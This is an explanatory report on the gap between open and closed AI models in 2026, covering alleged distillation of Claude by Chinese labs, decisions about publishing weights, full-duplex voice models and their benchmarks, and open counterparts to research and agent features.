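On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, who spread the requests across large networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned.

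Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses and data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would give a student model the steps as well as the result. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published.

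The White House took up the complaint in April with a memo alleging "industrial-scale campaigns", and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba as well, alleging that it used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

The dispute sharpened after Kimi K3 launched. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes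 experts who saw no evidence for the charge and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

Xian counted from 1 July, but Fable 5 had come out on 9 June, 37 days before K3. That is still too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch. But it may be long enough to collect Fable 5's answers and use them in the last stages of training, a possibility that Xian's joke doesn't address. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on six Chinese companies. As summarised in Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), the advisory alleges that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

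Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also from September, mentions one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

Other American companies defended distillation. In July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. The signatories called distillation an essential technique and asked the government to target unlawful access specifically. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that American companies lobby instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

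### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation?

CyberScoop reports that the three American agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Some distillation probably took place, given how specific Anthropic's account is, but the claim that it is the core of the strategy is much harder to support.

Anthropic can count suspicious requests, but it can't see what a rival did with the answers, and the rival has good reason not to disclose it. Properly estimating how much the answers helped would require training the same model twice, with and without them, and only the accused companies could do that.

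Even the amount of data is uncertain. Nathan Lambert suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, MiniMax would have collected around 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. Lambert thinks 100 billion could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. But the agencies describe "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges, which would fit far fewer tokens per exchange.

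MiniMax made almost ninety times as many requests as DeepSeek, yet the leading open models that spring came from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. This is some evidence that the number of requests alone doesn't determine which developers catch up, although Anthropic may have missed a lot of traffic, and DeepSeek may have relied on other teacher models.

Some researchers look for signs that one model was trained on another's outputs by checking for phrases the other often uses. By this method, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch isn't sure how far to trust the method, because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

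Kratsios argued in April that abilities gained through distillation may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic had already tightened its checks in February, yet Moonshot still came closer to the frontier in July. Either the checks failed, as the agencies' account of K3 implies, or Moonshot didn't need Claude as much as its accusers think. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models may provide a better test, since rivals can't query an unreleased model. If open-model developers rely mainly on distillation, they should find it much harder to match whatever Anthropic builds next.

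### Paying users and training environments

Agents learn largely by trial and error in training environments. An environment might be a copy of a software project with a bug in it, or a simulated office with files and email, plus a program that checks whether the agent finished the job. Lambert and Epoch both think distillation can't replace this stage, so a follower has to build or buy environments and run the training itself.

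Companies with many paying users know which jobs matter and where their agents fail. Meta has more or less put a price on this knowledge. According to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*, customers who let Meta train on their prompts and the model's answers pay $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. The discounts are 12.5-fold and 21.25-fold, so the normal prices are $1.25 and $4.25. On a million input tokens and a million output tokens, Meta gives up $5.20 of the normal $5.50. Part of the discount may be meant to win customers, but Meta clearly wants the data.

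Meta also built its own coding agent, Muse Code, and trained the model together with it, according to a Meta explanation quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic had a long head start with coding agents. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that it has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released Claude Code to everyone in May 2025. That money buys chips, and the work customers use Claude for shows Anthropic where the model makes mistakes.

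Developers that publish their models' weights lose some of this feedback, so they can learn little from a model even if it has many users. The hosting company Fireworks, which runs open models for its customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. When a business runs Kimi through a host like this, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, doesn't normally see what the business asked or whether the answer worked.

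This is consistent with open models trailing further behind on long agent tasks. But no published experiment shows how many months of the lead come from user data, and followers can partly make up for having less of it. Anthropic says that distillers also use Claude to write tens of thousands of training tasks.

### Why companies publish or withhold weights

A company a few months behind can't charge frontier prices, so it loses less by giving its model away than the leader would. Publishing the weights also wins users that an app would not, such as a European bank that would never send documents to a server in Beijing but can run Moonshot's Kimi on its own machines. After DeepSeek's success with R1, several Chinese companies followed its example, including Baidu, which had been committed to closed models. Moonshot still hopes to earn money from Kimi K3, as its licence terms for large hosts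 show.

Nvidia gains from open models whoever makes them, because the people who run them need chips. Amazon rents out computing power and has a similar motive for releasing Ergo. In July, the American start-up Thinking Machines published Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, under a licence that allows almost any use. It sells a service for customising open models, and releasing a strong model helps advertise that service. These motives are inferences from what the companies sell. The investor Tunguz describes the wider effect as a cycle in which closed models pull ahead, then open ones copy them and push prices down.

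Meta's releases show how quickly a company can change its policy on publishing weights. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models for years, and in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg called open source the path forward. But on 8 April 2026, the company released Muse Spark with closed weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called it a "clean break" from Llama. Muse Spark 1.2, released on 5 August, was also closed. Five days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse model, and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

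In an essay quoted by Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), Zuckerberg says he wants American open models to be the best in the world. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, sees a more ordinary motive, which is to get Meta's AI onto computers and other devices that Meta doesn't control. Neither motive explains why Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April. Meta had just spent heavily to rebuild its AI effort after a lukewarm reception for Llama, and it may have wanted to sell the result.

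Meta's decision not to publish Muse Spark's weights at launch had a large effect on the measured lag. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index, almost level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 62 days earlier. Twelve days after Muse Spark's launch, Kimi K2.6 became the best open model with 151.6, a score closed models had passed five months earlier. If Meta had published the weights at launch, the release-day lag that April would have been about two months instead of five.

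Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others. For a long time, users of open models lost very little as a result. The closed Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 in September 2025, slightly less than an open Qwen model from July. Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.2, on 20 April 2026, the same day Moonshot published a stronger open model, K2.6. In November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, again without weights, and had claimed that it rivals the best American models. If it does, users of open models lose more than before when Alibaba keeps its best model closed.

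### Can followers keep pace?

*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a technique helps a follower catch up only if it helps the follower more than the leader. Inventing better methods doesn't favour the follower, because experiments also need chips, some inventions pay off most at large scale, and OpenAI and Google developed the most important ones, including reasoning models. A chip shortage does push companies toward efficient designs, though, and DeepSeek has produced several. Copying helps both sides. Only distillation clearly favours the follower, and Epoch estimates that it doesn't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

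Epoch AI therefore concluded in April that such companies probably can't compete at the frontier, and that the gap between America and China was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It allowed for exceptions, such as another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models.

The forecast has held up so far. No open model has taken the lead on a major general index. The lag averaged four months in the first half of the year and nearly five between K3 and K3.1 Pro. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. But eight months is a short test of a two- or three-year forecast, and a roughly constant lag also fits other explanations.

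K3 looks like the best counterexample because it came within seven weeks of the frontier on one index, but Moonshot may have caught up partly by spending more, as one would expect from Epoch's argument. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for R1, so training it on the same amount of text would take nearly three times as much compute.

Epoch also said that the leading developers can use their own models to speed up their research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the compute gap stayed the same. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before suggests that this speedup has begun. It hadn't yet lengthened the public lag when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

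## Voice modes from 2023 to 2026

The lags measured so far are for text models. A voice assistant also has to understand speech, produce it and time its replies. Open developers were early on timing. In September 2024 Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris, released Moshi, a model that listens while it speaks, and ChatGPT had nothing similar until July 2026. But Go, Kim and colleagues found in *Context Spanning* (2026) that Moshi solves only about 2% of a standard set of grade-school maths problems. The size of the voice lag therefore depends on whether a user mainly wants natural conversation or good answers.

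### A chain of three models

ChatGPT got its first voice mode in September 2023. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), it chained three models together. A speech-to-text model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a text-to-speech model read the reply aloud. The language model received only the transcript, so it couldn't tell a sarcastic "great" from a sincere one. Each model also added to the delay before the reply.

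A chain needs a rule for deciding when the user has finished speaking, usually a fixed length of silence. A short wait cuts off people who pause to think, but lengthening it slows every reply. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice systems, simulates a chain that waits half a second and then needs 0.7 seconds for processing, so its replies start 1.2 seconds after the user stops.

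Open models could transcribe speech, generate a reply and read it aloud before ChatGPT's voice mode existed. OpenAI had published the weights of Whisper, its transcription model, in September 2022, Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023, and open speech synthesizers were also available. A hobbyist had to connect the parts, and Llama 2 gave worse answers than ChatGPT, but the design was publicly known. This design also suits people who want control, because they can replace one part and keep the others, or run only the transcription locally, as Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin does.

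### One model that takes turns

OpenAI launched Advanced Voice Mode in the summer of 2024, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*. A single model takes in and generates audio, which cuts the delay and lets it respond to tone of voice. But it still waits for silence before it answers, so a brief pause or background noise could register as the end of the user's turn and cause the model to talk over them.

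Open counterparts followed within months. *PersonaPlex* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2026) lists several turn-based speech models from this period, including Mini-Omni2, an October 2024 research project that aimed to be an open-source GPT-4o. Alibaba released a more serious substitute, Qwen2.5-Omni, in March 2025, about eight months after the first ChatGPT users got Advanced Voice Mode.

*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Qwen design divides the work. The "thinker", a language model that accepts speech, writes the text of the reply. The "talker" turns the reply into sound, and in Qwen2.5-Omni it receives the thinker's internal representations as well as its words. Qwen2.5-Omni has no turn detector of its own, so Roy and colleagues had to use one from another open model to test it.

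Alibaba published the weights of Qwen2.5-Omni and of Qwen3-Omni, which followed in September 2025, but the status of later versions is less clear. Chen and colleagues built their own system on Qwen3-Omni. For *DuplexAct-Bench*, Xing, Ding and colleagues (2026) accessed Qwen3.5-Omni through a remote interface. That doesn't prove its weights are closed, because they also used a remote interface for a VoiceChat model from Nvidia, which does publish VoiceChat weights. But Alibaba often keeps its best models closed, so Qwen3-Omni is the safer choice for someone who needs a version they can keep.

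### Listening while speaking

In a full-duplex connection, such as a telephone call, both sides can transmit at once. Advanced Voice Mode is half-duplex, like a walkie-talkie, so only one side can transmit at a time.

Moshi divides time into frames of 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 a second. A separate program called Mimi compresses the sound in each frame into a handful of codes. Moshi takes in the user's latest codes at every frame and predicts the next codes for its own voice, so the user's speech and its own run as parallel streams on one timeline. It also predicts the text of its own words slightly ahead of the sound, which improves the content of its speech. When Moshi isn't speaking, it predicts silence.

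This design needs no turn detector. Moshi learned from recorded conversations, in which people usually stop when interrupted and carry on after an "mhm", and it predicts its own side of a conversation from those patterns. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, puts Moshi's delay at 200 milliseconds on a single data-centre chip. The survey also notes that Moshi has a permissive licence and that Kyutai supplies compressed versions for local use.

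Because Moshi's weights were public, others could build on them. In January 2026, Nvidia released PersonaPlex, which Roy and colleagues made by training Moshi further on about 2,250 hours of artificial dialogue. The training took six hours on eight chips. Before a conversation, the user supplies a written role, such as an agent for a health insurer, and a short voice recording. PersonaPlex then plays that role in that voice. Commercial systems let customers set the role but offer only fixed voices, and OpenAI prevents GPT-Live from imitating a real person.

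MiniCPM-o 4.5, also from 2026, combines full-duplex speech with vision. Chen and colleagues show that a turn-based model can be made full-duplex with little additional training. They left all 30 billion parameters of Qwen3-Omni unchanged and trained 97 million new ones, about 0.3% as many, in roughly 30 hours on one chip. The 30 hours don't include training Qwen3-Omni or the voice that speaks its words. At each frame, their model outputs either part of a word or a timing token, such as a pause or the start of a turn, and a set of rules blocks any token that makes no sense at that moment.

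OpenAI replaced Advanced Voice Mode with GPT-Live on 8 July 2026. GPT-Live processes input while it generates output, and it decides many times a second whether to speak, wait, interrupt or use a tool. It can also say "mhmm" while the user is talking. Unlike Moshi, it passes questions that need a web search or careful reasoning to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch) and keeps the conversation going in the meantime.

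Willison (2026) tested GPT-Live before its release and found that it interrupted to laugh at things that weren't jokes, including a question about where owls hide during the day. OpenAI seems to have made this rarer.

| Design | ChatGPT | Open counterpart | Lag of the open side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of three models | September 2023 | Whisper, Llama 2 and an open synthesizer, July 2023 | 2 months ahead |
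| Turn-based speech model | July 2024 (first users) | Mini-Omni2, October 2024 | About 3 months |
| | | Qwen2.5-Omni, March 2025 | About 8 months |
| Full-duplex speech model | July 2026 | Moshi, September 2024 | About 22 months ahead |
| Full-duplex with handover to a text model | July 2026 | MoshiRAG, 2026 | Roughly none |

The dates show when each design became available, regardless of how well it worked. OpenAI also wasn't the only company on the closed side to use two models. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Thinking Machines had already paired a fast speaking model with a slower reasoning model.

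### Telling a pause from the end of a turn

Full-Duplex-Bench, the most widely used test of conversational timing, plays recorded speech to a model. Its main measure is the takeover rate, the share of clips in which the model takes the turn. This rate should be low when the user pauses mid-turn and high when the user has finished. The benchmark also interrupts the model with a new request, and a GPT model rates how well the reply fits on a scale from 0 to 5.

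Nvidia's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) introduces another open full-duplex model, VoiceChat, and compares it with older systems. GPT-Realtime is the turn-based speech model that OpenAI sells to developers, and Gemini Live is Google's voice system.

| Model | Weights | Takeover in natural pauses (lower is better) | Takeover when the user has finished (higher is better) | Delay before replying | Relevance after an interruption |
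|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoiceChat | Open | 25.5% | 81.5% | 0.45 s | 4.33 |
| PersonaPlex | Open | 43.1% | 90.8% | 0.17 s | 4.29 |
| Moshi | Open | 98.0% | 94.1% | 0.27 s | 0.77 |
| GPT-Realtime | Closed | 12.0% | 100% | 1.47 s | 3.85 |
| Gemini Live 2.0 | Closed | 31.0% | 65.5% | 1.30 s | 3.38 |

Moshi responds 94.1% of the time when the user has finished speaking, but it also takes over in 98% of pauses, so it talks almost regardless of what the user does. Subtracting the pause rate from the response rate gives a rough measure of how well a model tells the two situations apart. The result is −4 points for Moshi, 35 for Gemini Live, 48 for PersonaPlex, 56 for VoiceChat and 88 for GPT-Realtime. By this measure, open models had passed an old version of Gemini Live, but GPT-Realtime, OpenAI's turn-based model, was still well ahead. However, it takes about a second and a half to answer, whereas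 people often start speaking slightly before the other person has finished.

The short delays reported for open models are less certain than they look, so they are a poor basis for buying hardware. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) warns that Full-Duplex-Bench can count speech from before the end of the turn as a takeover, which raises the takeover rate and shortens the measured delay. PersonaPlex's delay was 0.17 seconds on Full-Duplex-Bench, but He and colleagues measured a median of 3.3 seconds, and *People Making Conversation* (Bastani and Modarressi, 2026) reports 1.1 seconds.

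A high relevance score also doesn't mean that an answer is correct. PersonaPlex outscored GPT-Realtime on relevance, yet it got 24.4% on the spoken version of OpenBookQA, a set of four-option elementary science questions on which guessing would score 25%. MiniCPM-o 4.5 got 87.7%, so not every open full-duplex model has poor knowledge.

Bastani and Modarressi gave each system unscripted conversations between people, each cut off at a moment when one speaker paused and the listener stayed quiet. Moshi stayed silent at 39% of these pauses and PersonaPlex at 22%, compared with at most 2% for GPT-Realtime, Gemini Live and xAI's Grok Voice. GPT-Realtime did well on Full-Duplex-Bench, and the set-up explains much of the difference. Bastani and Modarressi mostly had the closed systems respond whenever a silence detector fired. With OpenAI's alternative detector, which estimates from the words whether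 the user has finished, GPT-Realtime responded more slowly but stayed silent hardly more often.

In the same test, the open model PersonaPlex tended to talk for too long. Its median reply was 7.8 times as long as the person's, compared with 3.3 to 3.6 times for Moshi, Gemini Live and GPT-Realtime. The test software may account for some of this, since its recordings stopped after 30 seconds and could contain more than one reply.

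### GPT-Live against the open models

OpenAI mostly compared GPT-Live with its own earlier models. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench. In August and September 2026, He et al. tested GPT-Live alongside open models, using the same recorded user speech for all of them. One of the open models, Freeze-Omni, adds speech to a text model without changing that model's weights.

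| System | Weights | Timing | Spoken tasks | Consistency over a long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | Closed | 86% | 34 of 50 | 85% |
| Gemini Live (3.1 Flash) | Closed | 77% | 36 of 50 | 88% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | Closed | 70% | 35 of 50 | 67% |
| PersonaPlex | Open | 68% | 9 of 50 | 30% |
| Freeze-Omni | Open | 57% | 4 of 50 | 35% |
| Moshi | Open | 41% | 3 of 50 | 14% |
| Chain with GPT-4o mini | Closed text model | 49% | 38 of 50 | 75% |

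The timing score covers pauses, interruptions and similar situations. The spoken tasks include logic puzzles, counting down to an agreed word, and staying quiet while the user thinks aloud. The last column shows how often a system's answer fitted what the user had told it earlier. Some questions were traps, such as asking which shop to go to when the user had never named one.

GPT-Live's lead in timing depends heavily on where He and colleagues measured it. They timed every system at the user's end, and GPT-Live's speech took about a second and a half to get there. This network delay pushed many of its early replies past the end of the user's turn. PersonaPlex ran locally and had no such delay. When timed at OpenAI's server, GPT-Live spoke during 28 of 30 pauses, and its timing score fell to 56%, below PersonaPlex's 68%. The instructions for the closed systems mentioned correcting the user's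 grammar on request, which may have encouraged GPT-Live to speak early. Still, the evidence that GPT-Live has better timing than the best open models is weak.

The open full-duplex models in the test clearly gave worse answers. On the logic puzzles, all three closed systems and the chain got ten out of ten, while PersonaPlex and Moshi got three. The chain did best overall on spoken tasks, using GPT-4o mini, a small text model from July 2024. None of the open full-duplex models came close to it, so by that standard they were more than two years behind. MiniCPM-o 4.5, which has far broader knowledge than PersonaPlex, wasn't in the test and might have narrowed the gap.

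Chen and colleagues ran their converted Qwen3-Omni on the same test. It passed 13 of the 50 tasks and gave consistent answers 53% of the time, more than any other open full-duplex model but less than the closed ones. Their company, AveraLabs, also made the test, and they graded their own model mainly on its text output, whereas the other models' answers had to be understood from their speech.

Xing and colleagues found a smaller gap in handling interruptions. To pass, a system had to stop talking in time and then answer the new request adequately. GPT-Realtime-2.1 did this in 48% of cases, PersonaPlex in 36% and MiniCPM-o 4.5 in 25%. The open models had more trouble when told partway through a conversation to stay silent. Gemini 2.5 stayed silent in 80% of cases and the best locally run model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, in 10%. Closed models aren't reliably good at this either, since GPT-Realtime-2.1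 did so in 4%.

### Why a fast speech model reasons poorly

A full-duplex model has to finish processing each 80-millisecond frame before the next one arrives, or the delay keeps growing. That limits how large the model can be on given hardware. Moshi has 7 billion parameters, hundreds of times fewer than Kimi K3.

Moshi's fixed frame rate also limits how much it can reason before answering. It produces at most one token (a piece of text) per frame, or 12.5 a second. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek's R1 may write thousands of tokens before it answers. At Moshi's pace, even 1,000 tokens would take 80 seconds, which is too long a pause for a phone conversation.

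Sound also fills a model's memory quickly. PersonaPlex can take in 2,048 frames, or 164 seconds of conversation, which is about 400 words at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. Bastani and Modarressi asked systems about something said within the previous two minutes. The open models answered 17% to 22% of the questions correctly and the closed ones 41% to 60%. The comparison favours the closed systems because they received most of the conversation as text, while the open ones received it as audio.

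Training a text model on audio can also make it forget some of what it knew. Moshi began as a text model and was then trained on 7 million hours of audio, which changed the weights that held its knowledge. Freeze-Omni keeps its text model's weights fixed to avoid this. On VoiceBench, a test of spoken questions and instructions, Freeze-Omni averages 55.2 and Moshi 29.5. MiniCPM-o 4.5 averages 76.1, although a different AI judge scored some of its answers. Freezing the weights isn't enough by itself, since Freeze-Omni passed four times out of 50 in the test by He and colleagues.

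Until July 2026, according to Willison, ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model with a 2024 knowledge cutoff. Willison had mostly stopped using it to work through ideas because the model was too weak. OpenAI released a better voice model, GPT-Realtime-2, to developers in May 2026. The company described it as its first voice model with "GPT‑5‑class reasoning", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI has 3 new AI voice models*.

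OpenAI's own tests show how far ChatGPT's voice had fallen behind its text. Advanced Voice Mode scored 45.3% on GPQA's science questions, according to *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, while GPT-Live scored 84.2% at its highest reasoning setting. On the web-search test BrowseComp, Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.7% and GPT-Live scored 75.2%. R1 had reached 71.5% on the hardest GPQA questions in January 2025. For the next year and a half, someone willing to wait could probably have got better answers to science questions by connecting R1 to open transcription and speech software than by using ChatGPT's voice mode.

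### Handing hard questions to a text model

GPT-Live avoids the trade-off between speed and reasoning by running a voice model and a text model separately on the same conversation. In ChatGPT, paying users choose how much reasoning the text model does. Developers can connect GPT-Live to a newer OpenAI model or to one from another company, and they pay $0.05 a minute for the voice part. A business could therefore use GPT-Live with an open-weight model it runs itself. It could choose and change the text model, but OpenAI would still receive the audio.

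MoshiRAG, which Kyutai researchers helped to build, makes a similar handover with open parts. Go and colleagues describe the steps:

1. A transcription model keeps a running text of what the user says.
2. When the speech model needs outside information, it outputs a special token that triggers a request to a text model.
3. The speech model begins its answer with words that don't depend on the result.
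4. The result arrives, and the speech model uses it in the rest of the answer.

Moshi alone correctly answers 22.8% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while MoshiRAG, handing over to GPT-4.1, answers 78.2%. On the grade-school maths problems, the handover raises the score from 2.1% to 43.2%.

But MoshiRAG loses some of the information it receives. For the maths problems, GPT-4.1 supplied a correct result 70.8% of the time, so MoshiRAG lost more than a third of the correct results. Go and colleagues blame the way it compresses the text and mixes it into the signal carrying the user's voice, which can blur exact figures. Their own system, Context Spanning, inserts the result into the speech model's timeline as ordinary text. It received correct results for 75.7% of the problems and answered 67.4% correctly, so it lost a much smaller share.

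Inserting the text is also fast. The speech model can process 256 frames of it in 62 milliseconds, within its 80-millisecond limit, but 600 frames take 86 milliseconds, slightly too long. The text model's thinking time matters more. With Google's Gemma 4, an open model, the result took about a second to arrive, and the system still solved 62.5% of the maths problems. A user can therefore get most of the benefit without a closed model.

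The drawback of Context Spanning, which Go and colleagues built on PersonaPlex, is worse timing. On Full-Duplex-Bench, it takes over in 82% of natural pauses, compared with 43% for PersonaPlex. In a test that requires the assistant to use tools, such as a booking service, it interrupted the user in 74% of cases, compared with 14% for GPT-Realtime.

It completed 47% of the tasks in that test, behind GPT-Realtime with 60% and Gemini Live with 54% but ahead of MoshiRAG with 28%. Nvidia's VoiceChat, which calls tools directly and speaks a prepared phrase while it waits, completed 33%. VoiceChat was about as good as Gemini Live at picking the right tool, but it often gave the tool the wrong details. Nvidia advises giving it no more than five tools, and users can't interrupt it while one is running.

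KAME, another full-duplex system, queries a text model at fixed intervals whether or not the conversation requires it. Go and colleagues consider this wasteful, and it would be for someone who pays by the token or runs the text model at home.

### Languages and finished apps

Most open full-duplex models work best in English, and some barely support other languages. Xing and colleagues tested three of their seven locally run systems only in English and the other four in English and Chinese. Freeze-Omni tended to switch to Chinese when counting, so He and colleagues had to tell it to use English. Fukuda and colleagues found that the Japanese full-duplex models they compared gave worse answers than the English ones and were worse at telling a pause from the end of a turn.

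Closed systems also have gaps in language coverage. OpenAI tuned GPT-Live for the most popular languages in ChatGPT and admits that in some others it has a foreign accent or isn't fluent. But it also sells developers a live translation model that accepts more than 70 languages and speaks 13. No shared test covers enough languages to measure how many months open models trail closed ones. For a speaker of a smaller language, a chain is the safer choice, since transcription and text models generally cover many more languages than full-duplex models do.

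The largest difference is in how complete the product is. GPT-Live reached phones and web browsers worldwide on launch day, and Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* reports that the launch included free users. GPT-Live shows weather and sports results on screen while it talks, and it can use ChatGPT's search, memory and uploaded files. It also checks its own speech during the conversation and can offer a crisis line. A person who downloads PersonaPlex gets a model that can hold a conversation in a chosen voice, but has to find or build the other features.

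ChatGPT's voice app was also incomplete at launch. It had no live video or screen sharing, so people who wanted those had to use the older voice modes. According to Thurrott (2026), it didn't support connected apps or plugins either. OpenAI has kept updating it, and LLM Reference's *GPT-Live Models by OpenAI* (2026) lists a second generation, GPT-Live-1.1, from October. The comparisons from August and September may therefore already make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

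Privacy is the clearest reason to accept a less polished local voice model, because recordings can stay on the user's own hardware. OpenAI keeps voice recordings for 30 days, according to Axios, though users can delete them sooner and OpenAI doesn't train on them unless a user agrees.

For now, someone who wants good spoken answers from open models should probably build a chain around a recent text model. Its reasoning would trail the frontier by about three to six months, as open text models do, but it would feel like the ChatGPT voice mode of 2023, with a wait before each reply and trouble with pauses. PersonaPlex avoids those waits, but its users have to either accept much weaker answers or connect it to a text model and tolerate more interruptions.

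## Web research, memory, images and agents

Like voice assistants, the other features people pay for need more than a model. ChatGPT needs a search index to write a research report, and somewhere to keep old conversations so it can remember a user. An agent that books a trip needs connections to other apps, permission to act in them, and a way to check with the user before it spends money. OpenAI also designs an interface that hides all this and pays people to fix what breaks. Moonshot and DeepSeek supply none of these things when they publish a model's weights.

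Other programmers have often built open versions of these features quickly. The lag in this table is the time between a major commercial launch and an early open counterpart that people could use, however well it worked.

| Feature | Commercial launch | Open counterpart | Lag of the open side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long web research | Gemini Deep Research, December 2024 | GPT Researcher, 2023 | About a year or more ahead |
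| | | Tongyi DeepResearch, September 2025 | 9 months |
| Memory across conversations | ChatGPT, February 2024 (first users) | MemGPT, October 2023 | 4 months ahead |
| Images from text | DALL·E 2, July 2022 (paid access) | Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 1 month |
| Editing images by instruction | ChatGPT with GPT-4o, March 2025 | FLUX.1 Kontext, June 2025 | 3 months |
| Video from text | Sora, December 2024 | HunyuanVideo, December 2024 | None |
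| Operating a browser or computer | OpenAI's Operator, January 2025 | UI-TARS, January 2025 | None |
| Always-on personal agent | Google's Gemini Spark, May 2026 (announced) | OpenClaw, January 2026 | 4 months ahead |

GPT Researcher, MemGPT and OpenClaw are free programs that work with many language models, including closed ones, and all three came out before their commercial counterparts. A few good programmers can build such a program on someone else's model. The other open products required a developer to train a new model and give it away.

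### Research reports

A research agent breaks a question into parts, searches the web, reads pages and searches again for whatever is missing, then writes a report with citations. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of nine such systems, dates GPT Researcher to 2023, Google's agent to 2024 and OpenAI's to 2025. But GPT Researcher relied on ordinary language models, which in 2023 had no special training for long searches.

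Alibaba trained Tongyi DeepResearch, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, specifically for web research. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) reports that it scores 32.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's research tool. It trails OpenAI's tool on BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts, by 43.4% to 51.5%.

Both tests have short answers, whereas most people want a readable report. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trained a family of open models to write reports as well. They graded each attempt in training with a reward

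$$R = 0.75\,s + 0.25\,f\,s$$

where *s* is the share of the task's requirements that the answer met and *f* is the share of checkable citations that supported the claim. A report that met every requirement but had only half its citations right would earn 0.875. Good citations in a useless report would earn nothing, because *s* multiplies both terms.

QUEST's 35-billion-parameter model scored 48.2% on DeepResearch Bench, which grades whole reports, compared with 47.0% for OpenAI's tool and 50.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. On LiveResearchBench, which also tests long reports, it scored 68.2, behind GPT-5's 73.1 but ahead of Tongyi's 56.3. A 30-billion-parameter model that Xie and colleagues trained with the same recipe scored 74.1, slightly above GPT-5. The DeepResearch Bench result may overstate QUEST's ability, because its training on reports used that benchmark's four grading criteria.

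Xie and colleagues published their weights, data and training code, but QUEST still depends on closed services. It gets Google results through Serper and the text of web pages through Jina. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini summarises the pages and condenses the agent's notes when they grow too long. Xie and colleagues suggest running their smaller models locally for private work in medicine and law, but anyone who did so with the standard set-up would still send the research history to OpenAI. A local model could replace GPT-5-mini, perhaps with some loss of quality. The search service is much harder to replace, because hardly anyone can index the web themselves.

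The software also affects the score a great deal. QUEST's largest model scored 45.5% on BrowseComp with its usual note-keeping and 64.6% when the software deleted the history each time it filled up.

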